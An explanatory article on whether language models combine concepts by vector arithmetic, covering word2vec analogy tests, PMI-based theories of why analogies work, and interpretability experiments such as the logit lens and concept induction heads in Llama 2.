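# Vector arithmetic inside language models: do models add concept vectors to produce their answers?

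## What is vector arithmetic on words, and what would it mean for a language model to use it?

Vector arithmetic on words means adding and subtracting the vectors that represent words to get a vector that represents another word. A word embedding model, such as word2vec (2013), gives each word in its vocabulary a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers learned from the words that tend to occur near it in text. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a result whose nearest word is *queen*. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities of this kind in 2013. Lee, Canby and colleagues, in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), think this finding probably helped make linear representations a prominent idea in neural network research.

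Modern language models also turn words into vectors and add vectors. The question is whether they combine concepts this way, for example whether a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with *Warsaw* by adding something like "capital of" to something like "Poland". Answering it takes some care, because every current model of this type adds vectors at every step, whatever it is doing, and a researcher can often do arithmetic on a model's vectors that the model itself never performs.

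### King and queen in two dimensions

Suppose that each word had only two numbers, one for royalty (1 for royal, 0 for not) and one for gender (1 for male, −1 for female). Then *man* is (0, 1), *woman* is (0, −1), *king* is (1, 1) and *queen* is (1, −1), and

king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1),

which is *queen*. The subtraction cancels the gender and leaves (1, 0), pure royalty, and adding that to *woman* gives a royal woman. Drawn on paper, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, hence the name parallelogram arithmetic for the general recipe: to solve "a is to b as c is to what?", compute b − a + c and take the nearest word vector.

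The numbers in real word vectors have no labels such as "royalty", a concept usually corresponds to a direction that combines many dimensions, and the sum is at best close to its target. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Vector arithmetic also always returns a word, even when none is close to the sum. Without *queen* in the list above, the nearest word to (1, −1) would be *woman*, although the sum would be the same.

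### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. One example is GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is", the largest version of GPT-2 first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Each of the five words in this prompt is one token. The model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, has 50,257 entries, according to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. Each entry has an embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers. The model looks up the five embeddings in a table and adds to each a vector that marks the token's position in the sequence.

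The model now has five running vectors, one per token, which its 48 layers change little by little. The running vector at one position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (FFN). Attention moves information between positions. The model needs it for this prompt because it predicts the next token from the position of the last one, *is*, whose embedding contains no information about Poland. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a head computes a vector from the residual stream at each position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The FFN then transforms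 the vector at each position separately, with a non-linear function.

Both parts write their results in the same way. If x is the vector at some position and o is the output of an attention or FFN step, then

x_next = x + o.

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added, as Elhage and colleagues point out. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

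After the last layer the model compares the final state at *is* with the unembeddings, one vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. This gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(u_t · x) / Σ_s exp(u_s · x),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model by this formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which the model applies layer normalisation, a rescaling of x to a standard size, before the comparison. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out for simplicity, and so does the example below, but it has a practical consequence: the effect of adding a given o depends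 on how long x already is.

GPT-2 uses one table for both embeddings and unembeddings, but unembedding does not reverse embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can only embed a token and unembed it. At best, this model learns which token tends to follow each token, so that *Barack* gives *Obama* rather than *Barack* again.

The dot product makes it possible to work out exactly what an addition does to the scores, at least at the last step. Since u_t · (x + o) = u_t · x + u_t · o, a given vector o changes the score of each token by an amount that does not depend on x. Let the four word vectors of the previous example serve as unembeddings, let the state be *king*, (1, 1), and add woman − man = (0, −2), a vector for the step from male to female:

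| Token | Score before | Change | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | −2 | 0 | 9% |
| man | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3% |
| queen | 0 | +2 | 2 | 64% |
| woman | −1 | +2 | 1 | 24% |

The added vector raises the scores of *queen* and *woman* equally, so *queen* scores higher because the state already contained royalty. The same would hold for a relation vector, one fixed vector that should turn any country into its capital. Adding it just before the output could raise the scores of capitals above those of countries, but the state for Poland would already have to give *Warsaw* a higher score than *Beijing*. A vector added earlier still passes through non-linear layers, so the simple sum no longer fully explains the output.

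### Directions, sums and use

People discussing vector arithmetic in language models tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that concepts correspond to directions in the model's vector space. The second is that adding these directions gives vectors that match other concepts. The third is that the model itself does this addition and that its output depends on the result.

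The claim about directions is the most general. If there is a gender direction, then how far a hidden state extends along it measures how male or female the represented concept is. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the broad form of this idea as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is very hard to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be excluded from the "some".

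Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data whenever they make such a claim. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. Their example is a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on OthelloGPT, an existing small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's hidden states, distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy.

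Concepts can lie along directions even when vector arithmetic gives the wrong word. If *queen* moves from (1, −1) to (1, −3) in the toy example, the sign of the second number still separates female words from male ones, so the gender direction is intact. But king − man + woman still gives (1, −1), which is now closer to *woman* than to *queen* in straight-line distance. The four words form a parallelogram only if the step from *man* to *king* roughly matches the step from *woman* to *queen* in both length and direction.

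Researchers test for this by taking vectors out of a model and doing the addition themselves. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, for example, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) transformed hidden states from Llama 2 and obtained Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. This kind of result is evidence about how the vectors are positioned relative to one another, but it leaves open whether the model itself ever computes the sum.

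Showing that a language model uses vector arithmetic requires evidence about what the model does with its vectors. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation (a linear function of the hidden state recovers the feature) from using it (changing the representation changes the output to match), and they find that the literature often conflates the two. Even their test of use seems too weak on its own to show vector arithmetic, because a model may well respond to a gender vector that a researcher adds without ever adding one itself.

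Showing that a model adds vectors is also not enough, because every layer computes x + o. A layer that turns a Poland-like state into a Warsaw-like state has trivially added the difference between them. For this to be arithmetic in the sense of word2vec, o has to be nearly the same for Poland, China and Somalia. If o varies freely from country to country, the layer is working as a lookup table. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) formally states the stricter condition that there is a task vector which, when added to any word vector that belongs to the task, makes the correct answer the highest-scoring token.

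### Reading, inserting and removing a vector

Most of the experiments on this question rely on three techniques. One is the logit lens, which reads a hidden state by scoring it against the unembeddings as if it were the final one. Applied after every layer, it shows which token the model would output if it stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes this as setting all later updates to zero. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the early layers often decode as nonsense, that somewhat later ones give guesses of the right part of speech, and that the guesses then converge on the final answer, often well before the last layer. The logit lens works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinate system across layers.

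This is not guaranteed, however. The plain logit lens does poorly on the open models GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M, which was one reason for developing the tuned lens, a variant that learns a correction for each layer. The lens can also bring up tokens that the model is not about to output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that readings of this kind can contain facts that a model has been explicitly instructed not to reveal.

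In patching, a researcher records an activation while the model runs on one prompt, then replaces the corresponding activation with it, or adds it there, during a run on another prompt. If the output changes as predicted, the vector is enough to produce the effect in that setting, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on the same mechanism without the intervention. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) patched FFN outputs from a prompt about capitals into unrelated text.

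Ablation removes either a whole component, such as an FFN, or a single direction. Removing a direction d of length 1 from a state x gives x − (x · d)d. For example, removing the gender direction (0, 1) from *queen* leaves (1, 0), which gives *king* and *queen* equal scores. If performance collapses after an ablation, the output depended on what was removed. If removing a direction has no effect, the model either did not use that direction or holds the same information elsewhere.

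*Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a blog post on word2vec-style structure in embeddings, reports that a simple linear regression very cleanly recovers a direction for the number of characters in a token. One reader then tested this direction in Pythia-70M, a small open model that can predict where fixed-width lines should break, a task for which token length should be useful. Ablating the direction from the embeddings or adding it had little or no effect on these predictions. A reply in the same thread reports that intervening on this direction had a large effect in another model. These checks are informal, but they are a reason not to infer that a model uses a direction just because a regression recovers it cleanly.

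### Three ways in which an answer can be absent

Vector arithmetic is most interesting where the model cannot simply copy its answer, and "the answer is not there" can mean several things.

The answer may not occur in the prompt. For example, *Warsaw* does not appear in "The capital of Poland is", so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. Merullo and colleagues call such tasks abstractive. They call a task extractive when the prompt contains the answer, for instance in an earlier sentence stating that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. Attention can then copy the word forward, and no arithmetic is necessary. In the abstractive case, *Warsaw* is still in the vocabulary and has its own unembedding, so a single final state can point in the direction of that unembedding.

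The answer may also be a word that the model's tokenizer splits into several tokens. GPT-2 Medium, the model that Merullo and colleagues studied most closely, has a token for *purple* but splits *Purple* into *Pur* and *ple*, so *Purple* as a whole has no unembedding. A vector that turns lower case into upper case would have to map *purple* to *Pur*, which is also a piece of many other words, and the model would have to produce *ple* in a further step. *Purple* is split this way even when the whole word appears in the prompt. Such words are common, and *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that word2vec-style relations were hard to search for because most interesting entities take several tokens.

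Finally, the arithmetic may produce a concept that has no word. English calls a child whose parents have died an orphan but has no noun for a parent whose child has died. One can still compute orphan − child + parent, and the sum may lie where such a noun would belong, but the nearest-word test will return some existing word, just as it returned *woman* once *queen* was removed from the list. The logit lens has the same limitation because it can only rank tokens. A model could at most express the concept in a phrase, so evidence that it had formed such a vector would have to come from interventions, in which researchers add or remove the vector and check whether what the model writes about bereaved parents changes accordingly.

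## How well did arithmetic on word embeddings work, and why?

The king and queen example predates word2vec and came from a language model. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the input vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. They found that each relation had its own characteristic offset between words. Word2vec was a much simpler model for learning word vectors. Its developers wanted to improve the arithmetic and compared designs by how well it worked, but they did not train the model on analogies.

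### The analogy test

Word2vec has two versions. CBOW predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the middle word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues compared them in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), using a test they wrote. It had 8,869 semantic questions, such as Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ?, and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as great : greater :: tough : ?. They listed word pairs for 14 relations by hand and joined pairs into questions, so a fairly small number of facts produced many questions. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500.

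They answered the questions by parallelogram arithmetic and measured closeness by cosine similarity. Only an exact match counted, so synonyms were marked wrong. The test contains only single words, which leaves out names such as *New York*. Fixed phrases are a problem for addition anyway. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) point out in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" do not easily combine into "Air Canada".

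When both models used 640 numbers per word and the same 320 million words of training text, the recurrent network's vectors gave correct answers to 9% of the semantic questions and 36% of the syntactic ones, compared with 55% and 59% for skip-gram's. The best skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word and six billion words of text, reached 66% and 65%. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, added about ten percentage points.

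The examples in the same paper include both successes and failures. Paris − France + Italy gives *Rome*, but bigger − big + small gives *larger* instead of *smaller*, and Cu − copper + uranium gives *plutonium* instead of *U*. Mikolov and colleagues estimate that their table of examples would score only about 60% under the exact-match rule.

Accuracy differs greatly between relations. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) ran the same questions on skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, with the 100,000 most frequent words as possible answers. It also counted how often the two words of each pair occur near each other.

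| Relation | Example | Median co-occurrences of a pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| All capitals | Astana, Kazakhstan | 980 | 93.2% |
| Nationality adjective | Switzerland, Swiss | 3,147 | 91.8% |
| Plural noun | mouse, mice | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Comparative | great, greater | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Male and female | brother, sister | 1,855 | 83.6% |
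| Superlative | easy, easiest | 100.5 | 75.7% |
| City and state | Chicago, Illinois | 4,483 | 74.4% |
| Plural verb | work, works | 180 | 74.0% |
| Present participle | think, thinking | 334 | 66.3% |
| Past tense | walking, walked | 444 | 65.1% |
| Opposite | possibly, impossibly | 49 | 55.4% |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent, apparently | 46 | 50.0% |
| Currency | Angola, kwanza | 19 | 9.2% |

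The three relations with the rarest pairs also have the lowest scores. Frequency is not the only factor, since cities and their states co-occur most often but score only 74%. But capitals, the usual example after king and queen, are close to the best case.

### The rule that bars the input words

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that they discard the question's words when they search for the answer, so king − man + woman cannot return *king*, *man* or *woman*. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the same practice and give it as one reason the arithmetic finds the right word even when the sum does not equal that word's vector.

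The rule can produce a correct answer when the parallelogram is badly wrong. Suppose that *hand* is (0, 10), *hands* is (1, 10), *rat* is (10, 0) and *rats* is (10, 1). The two steps from singular to plural, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, so there is no common plural direction at all. Still,

hands − hand + rat = (1, 10) − (0, 10) + (10, 0) = (11, 0).

The nearest word is *rat*. The rule removes it, the runner-up is *rats*, and the test records a success.

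Let r be the step from a to b in the example pair, and r′ the step from c to the correct answer d. The sum, c + r, is at a distance from c equal to the length of r, and at a distance from d equal to the length of r − r′. Without the rule that excludes c as an answer, d can be closer to the sum than c is only if r − r′ is shorter than r. If the two steps are equally long, they must point within 60 degrees of each other. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so this would be a real test of whether the relation has a direction of its own.

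With the rule, d only has to be closer to the sum than the remaining words are. Where d is already the nearest neighbour of c, as *rats* may well be for *rat*, almost any small step, or none, gives the right answer. A high score is therefore ambiguous without knowing how often the nearest neighbour of c is correct with no arithmetic. Plurals and comparatives seem most exposed to this problem. Capitals are probably less exposed, because *Poland* has other close neighbours, such as *Polish* and the names of nearby countries, and the step has to pick *Warsaw* from among them. The *larger* example may be the opposite kind of failure. Perhaps the sum stayed close to *bigger* and, because the rule excluded *bigger*, the search returned a near-synonym.

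A language model doesn't use this rule. When it completes "The capital of Poland is", *Poland* is still a possible output, so *Warsaw* has to score higher than *Poland*.

### From co-occurrence to equal steps

None of this explains why the arithmetic works for any relation at all. The usual explanation starts from how often words occur near one another. The following invented percentages give the chance that a word near *king*, *queen*, *man* or *woman* is *his*, *her* or *throne*.

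| Nearby word | king | queen | Ratio | man | woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 4% | 1% | 4 | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| her | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | 0.5% | 2% | 1/4 |
| throne | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |

The percentages for *king* and *man* are quite different, but the ratio of *king* to *queen* equals the ratio of *man* to *woman* in every row. If this holds for every word v in the vocabulary, then

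p(v | king) / p(v | queen) = p(v | man) / p(v | woman).

Taking logarithms turns the equal ratios into equal differences:

log p(v | king) − log p(v | queen) = log p(v | man) − log p(v | woman).

So if each word's vector were the list of its log-probabilities, with one entry for every v, then *king* − *queen* would equal *man* − *woman*, and the four words would form an exact parallelogram. The logarithm is needed because the raw percentages in the first row differ by 3 points between *king* and *queen* but by 1.5 between *man* and *woman*.

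A word2vec vector has a few hundred entries and not one for every word in the vocabulary, so the argument needs another step. Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, a word vector for when it is in the middle and a context vector for when it is one of the neighbours. In the usual training method, negative sampling, the model learns to tell each real pair of neighbours from k random pairs. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out where this training leads if the vectors have enough room. For any word x and any neighbour v with context vector z_v,

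x · z_v = PMI(x, v) − log k, where PMI(x, v) = log [p(x, v) / (p(x) p(v))].

PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance. It equals log p(v | x) − log p(v). In the combination king − man + woman − queen, two words have a plus sign and two have a minus sign, so log p(v) and log k cancel. What remains is the difference between the two log-ratios, which is zero by assumption:

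(king − man + woman − queen) · z_v = 0 for every v.

If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so king − man + woman = queen.

The developers of GloVe, a rival to word2vec, conjectured this link between ratios and vector steps in 2014. Ethayarajh and colleagues later proved it in both directions for skip-gram vectors that fit the statistics exactly. Real vectors do not fit them exactly, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table covering every pair of 100,000 words. The proof also assumes that the ratios are equal, so it does not establish that real language has the regularity the arithmetic depends on.

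### Which conditions have to hold?

Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for conditions that involve only the words in the analogy. Their central quantity is the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [p(x | y) p(y | x)].

csPMI is high when each word makes the other likely. Under the paper's assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. The paper then gives three conditions for a fixed step to hold over a set of pairs. First, every pair must have the same csPMI, so the step from *man* to *woman* is as long as the step from *king* to *queen*. Second, for any two pairs, csPMI must be the same between the first words as between the second words, so the step from *man* to *king* is as long as the step from *woman* to *queen*. Third, the points for these four words must lie in one plane.

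The theorem needs a further condition, because four points in a plane can have equal opposite sides and form a bow tie instead of a parallelogram. With *man* at (0, 0), *woman* at (3, 1), *king* at (1, 1) and *queen* at (4, 0), both pairs of opposite sides match in length, but king − man + woman is (4, 2), not *queen*.

It also relies on strong assumptions, namely that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, that every word is equally likely to occur near another instance of itself, and that each context vector is the word vector multiplied by one common constant. In Wikipedia, the correlation between −csPMI and squared distance is 0.50, so −csPMI is only a rough measure of distance. Variation in csPMI is a better guide to which relations work. Across the 14 relations above, accuracy is lower where csPMI varies more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. Common capitals have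 the lowest variance and currencies the highest.

On this account, analogies are less reliable for rare word pairs because the vectors fit their statistics less well and a few chance occurrences can change their csPMI considerably. Analogies can also fail when words have several senses. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect open : closed :: high : low to fail, although it makes sense to a reader, because the statistics for each word mix all its meanings.

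Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrase instead of distance. A word paraphrases a set of words if the same neighbours occur around it as around all the words of the set together. For example, *king* paraphrases *man* and *royal* if the text near *king* looks like text in which *man* and *royal* both appear. For the analogy, they require that *king* with *woman* paraphrase *queen* with *man*:

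p(v | king, woman) ≈ p(v | queen, man) for every v.

Adding two PMI values multiplies the probabilities inside the logarithm. If *king* and *woman* occur independently of each other, both overall and in the neighbourhood of any given v, then

PMI(king, v) + PMI(woman, v) = log [p(v | king, woman) / p(v)],

and the same goes for *queen* and *man*. The paraphrase makes the two right-hand sides equal, so king + woman ≈ queen + man, which is the parallelogram again.

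In real text these words are not independent, and Allen and Hospedales account for the resulting errors. One term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and others measure the dependence within each pair of words. An analogy has two words on each side, so if *king* depends on *woman* about as much as *queen* depends on *man*, the dependence errors roughly cancel, and so does the log k from training. Nothing offsets these terms in a plain sum such as man + royal = king. On this theory, solving an analogy should often be easier than building a concept from its parts.

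They also show that a sum can land close to a word that is not a paraphrase, either because the errors happen to cancel or because they disappear when the model compresses the PMI table into a few hundred dimensions. A sum that lands on *queen* is therefore weaker evidence about meaning than it seems.

Allen and Hospedales object that Ethayarajh and colleagues give no motivation for csPMI, and that equal opposite sides do not make a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The condition that the four points lie in a plane answers most of the second objection, but it still allows a bow tie, in which two of the sides cross. Another of their arguments, made against older theories, seems more damaging. If word and context vectors were the same, the PMI table could have no negative eigenvalues, but in typical corpora it has some. This is also true if one set of vectors is a positive multiple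 of the other, so the argument applies to the csPMI theorem too. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealised and say that they need not hold exactly to have explanatory value. They also complain that Allen and Hospedales provide no systematic evidence that the mapping from paraphrases to vector sums holds in practice. This is fair, because the main illustration in *Analogies Explained* is the king and queen analogy itself, on one small corpus.

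This dispute weakens the ratio argument less than the csPMI theorem, because the ratio argument does not require word and context vectors to match. The paraphrase account has the advantage of explaining where the errors come from. *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts* (2023) extends that account, using a similar argument to show that CBOW vectors, and token embeddings from a model with bidirectional attention, can also have this linear structure, up to error terms.

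### Why would language have this regularity?

Neither theory explains why the ratios should match, or what happens when the vectors have too few dimensions to fit the statistics. Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses both questions.

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's training objective with a simpler approximation that behaves very similarly in experiments. With this approximation, the researchers could solve for the vectors at every moment of training, using only the corpus statistics and the training settings. In the solution, the model learns independent directions one after another. The finished vectors contain the top eigenvectors of a table that is almost the PMI table. These eigenvectors are the table's strongest patterns, and each assigns one number to every word.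 The earlier theories describe finished vectors that fit the statistics well, and this one also predicts the order in which the directions appear and which of them a model with few dimensions will keep. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops a related analysis for models that predict the next token, in which concepts again emerge as the principal components of the training statistics.

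In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) assume that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Suppose that two words of the same gender co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance and two of different gender 0.5 times, while the factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. Then *king* appears near *man* at 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 times chance, and *queen* appears near *man* at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 times, a ratio of 3. *Man* and *woman* appear near another *man* at 2.7 and 0.9 times chance, which is also a ratio of 3. The royalty factor cancels, so switching a word's gender has the same effect on its neighbours whether or not the word is royal. Earlier accounts had to assume these equal ratios, but here they follow from the independence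 of the attributes.

The logarithm turns this product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. A PMI table built from d attributes therefore has at most d + 1 patterns. Each word's vector is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute, so the parallelogram is exact in this idealised language.

Korchinski and colleagues derive several predictions that the earlier theories did not make. Analogies should work with few dimensions, as soon as the vectors have room for the relevant attributes, and relations based on strong attributes should work first. More dimensions should eventually hurt vectors built from raw co-occurrence ratios, but not those built from the logarithms of the ratios. This is because the raw table also contains patterns for combinations of attributes, such as royalty times gender. This pattern gives *king* and *woman* the value 1 and *man* and *queen*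 the value −1, so king − man + woman is 3 where *queen* is −1. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logarithmic version did better throughout, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimension. Their test is harder than the original one because the correct word must be the closest in the entire vocabulary, including the input words.

In 2020 Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues found that analogies still work after removing from the corpus every co-occurrence of the pairs that exemplify the relation, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. The attribute model predicts this surprising result, because gender affects how often *king* co-occurs with every other gendered word, and the direct pairs are a tiny part of the table. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little. The csPMI theorem fits this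 result poorly, because it ties the length of the step from *king* to *queen* to how often those two words co-occur, and Ethayarajh and colleagues rely on the errors being small for exactly these pairs.

In simulations of the model with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well despite random noise and with only 15% of the possible words included, once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. The model is still a great simplification, as its developers say. Words such as *bank* have several meanings, some attributes form hierarchies, and not all attributes are yes-or-no.

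Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the approach to concepts that vary continuously. They find that how often two months of the year co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are. They prove that the word vectors must then follow sine and cosine curves, which places the months on a closed loop, while historical years form an open curve with ripples. Vectors from Wikipedia match these predictions, as do the internal representations of large language models. The loop persists in vectors of moderate dimension even when no sentence contains two months, because many other words vary with the season.

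For vector arithmetic this is a negative result. On a perfect circle with one month every 30 degrees, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The question "January is to April as July is to what?" gives

April − January + July = (0, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−2, 1),

and the nearest month is June. The step of three months has the same length everywhere on the circle, but its direction changes with the starting month, so adding a fixed vector fails where a rotation by 90 degrees would give October.

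## Do a language model's hidden states support the same arithmetic?

Word2vec gives each word exactly one vector, so it is clear which vectors to add. A language model has an embedding for each token, but it also computes a new hidden state for every occurrence of that token at every layer.

A model's token embeddings are the closest match to word vectors, and they contain a weak version of the country-to-capital offset. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that the average difference between the embeddings of single-token countries and their capitals explains 18.58% of the variance for unseen countries, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. But a word made of several tokens has no single embedding. In a talk, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) explains that models seem to assemble the meaning of such a word at its last token, so the hidden state there is the natural substitute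 for a word vector.

### Athens − Greece + China in Llama 2

Feucht and colleagues tested these states in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. For each relation, they put the same prefix before every word, as in "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece". They ran each prompt separately and kept the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer. The prefix indicates what kind of word will follow. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the prefix "You will have to pay in", perhaps because a word like *real* is hard to recognize as a currency out of context. Accuracy on common capitals was slightly higher without a prefix.

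The researchers then computed Athens − Greece + China, and did the same for every other combination of two pairs. With raw hidden states, the right word (Beijing in this example) was the nearest to the result 47% of the time.

This test is easier than the original word2vec test in one way, because the only possible answers are the words in the task. The shorter list of capitals has 23 pairs, so the sum has to be closer to *Beijing* than to 45 other words, whereas the skip-gram vectors had to pick the answer from 100,000. It is harder in another way, because it doesn't exclude the input words. *China* remains a possible answer, so a step that barely moves the vector away from it fails. The wrong answers were often one of the three words in the sum.

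Feucht and colleagues suspected that the raw states did poorly because they contain much besides meaning, such as a word's spelling and sound. A toy example shows how this could spoil the arithmetic. Suppose that the first number says which country a word belongs to (0 for Greece, 2 for China), the second whether it is a capital, and the third where its first letter comes in the alphabet:

| Word | Country | Capital | First letter |
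|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Then Athens − Greece + China = (2, 1, −3). The first two numbers match *Beijing*, but the third comes from arithmetic on letters, which is meaningless. It puts the sum 5 away from *Beijing* and only 4.5 from *Athens*, so the nearest word is one of the inputs. Without the third number, the sum equals *Beijing*.

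### Heads that copy words and heads that copy tokens

A real hidden state has no labelled column for spelling, so the researchers needed another way to separate spelling from meaning. They used attention heads that copy earlier text, which they had studied in a previous paper.

Researchers call such heads induction heads. Suppose a prompt contains *waxwing*, which the tokenizer splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*, and a second *w* appears later. A token induction head at the second *w* attends to the earlier *ax* and raises the score of *ax* as the next token. This works for exact copying but not for translation, where the French *pommes de terre* must become *potatoes* and the tokens do not line up. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the whole word.

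To find them, they wrote prompts containing a random string of tokens, a name several tokens long, and the same random string again, so that the model should produce the name next. They recorded each head's output at the end of the second string and patched it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced entirely, so that there was nothing to copy. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the name's second token, one position later. A head that carries the whole name should raise that probability, while one that copies only the next token should have little effect on it. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of names and measured the probability of the first one.

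The two sets of heads overlap little and have different functions. When the researchers replaced each concept head's output with its average in Llama 2 7B, the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When they did the same to the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences instead of copying them word for word.

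They also moved the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating a Spanish word into Italian to a prompt translating a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. The model then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. This worked best with the 80 highest-scoring heads. According to Feucht, it succeeded almost 40% of the time, close to how often the model correctly translates Japanese into Chinese. The outputs of these heads therefore seem to contain a word's meaning without specifying its language.

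### The concept lens

Every head has two matrices that determine what it copies. The value matrix V reduces a hidden state of d numbers to a much smaller number m, and the output matrix O expands the result back to d numbers. If a head gave all its attention to one word, it would add OV times that word's state to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues add up these products for the 80 top concept heads:

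L_C = Σ O_(l,h) V_(l,h), summed over the heads (l, h) in C,

where l is the layer, h is the head's number within it, and C is the set of 80 heads. They call L_C the concept lens and multiply every hidden state by it before doing the arithmetic. For spelling and grammar, they use a token lens, L_T, which is the same sum over the 80 top token induction heads.

The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capitals, this matched the model's own accuracy when its prompt included five solved examples, but the comparison favors the arithmetic because the model, unlike the arithmetic, has to choose from its whole vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues report on their project page that on present participles, as in coding − code + dance = dancing, the token lens reached about 80%, compared with about 30% for raw states.

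These gains are fairly convincing because the researchers did not fit either lens to analogies. They chose the heads for how well those heads copy text, and the weights come from the model. But the lens applies heads from many layers to a single state, whereas in the model a state at one layer goes directly only into the next, so the lens isn't a step in the model's own computation. The researchers justify the method by citing earlier work in which similar sums across layers had succeeded.

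The title of their paper refers to "subspaces", but the full lens does not completely discard any direction. Each OV matrix has rank at most m, so it keeps at most m independent directions out of d, but the sum over 80 heads has full rank. The researchers therefore kept only the r strongest directions of the lens and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up down to r = 256, one sixteenth of the 4,096 dimensions. In the talk, Feucht concedes that reducing the rank did not improve accuracy, although one might expect it to if the discarded directions held only noise. So 256 dimensions are enough for this arithmetic, but the full lens already suppresses whatever was interfering.

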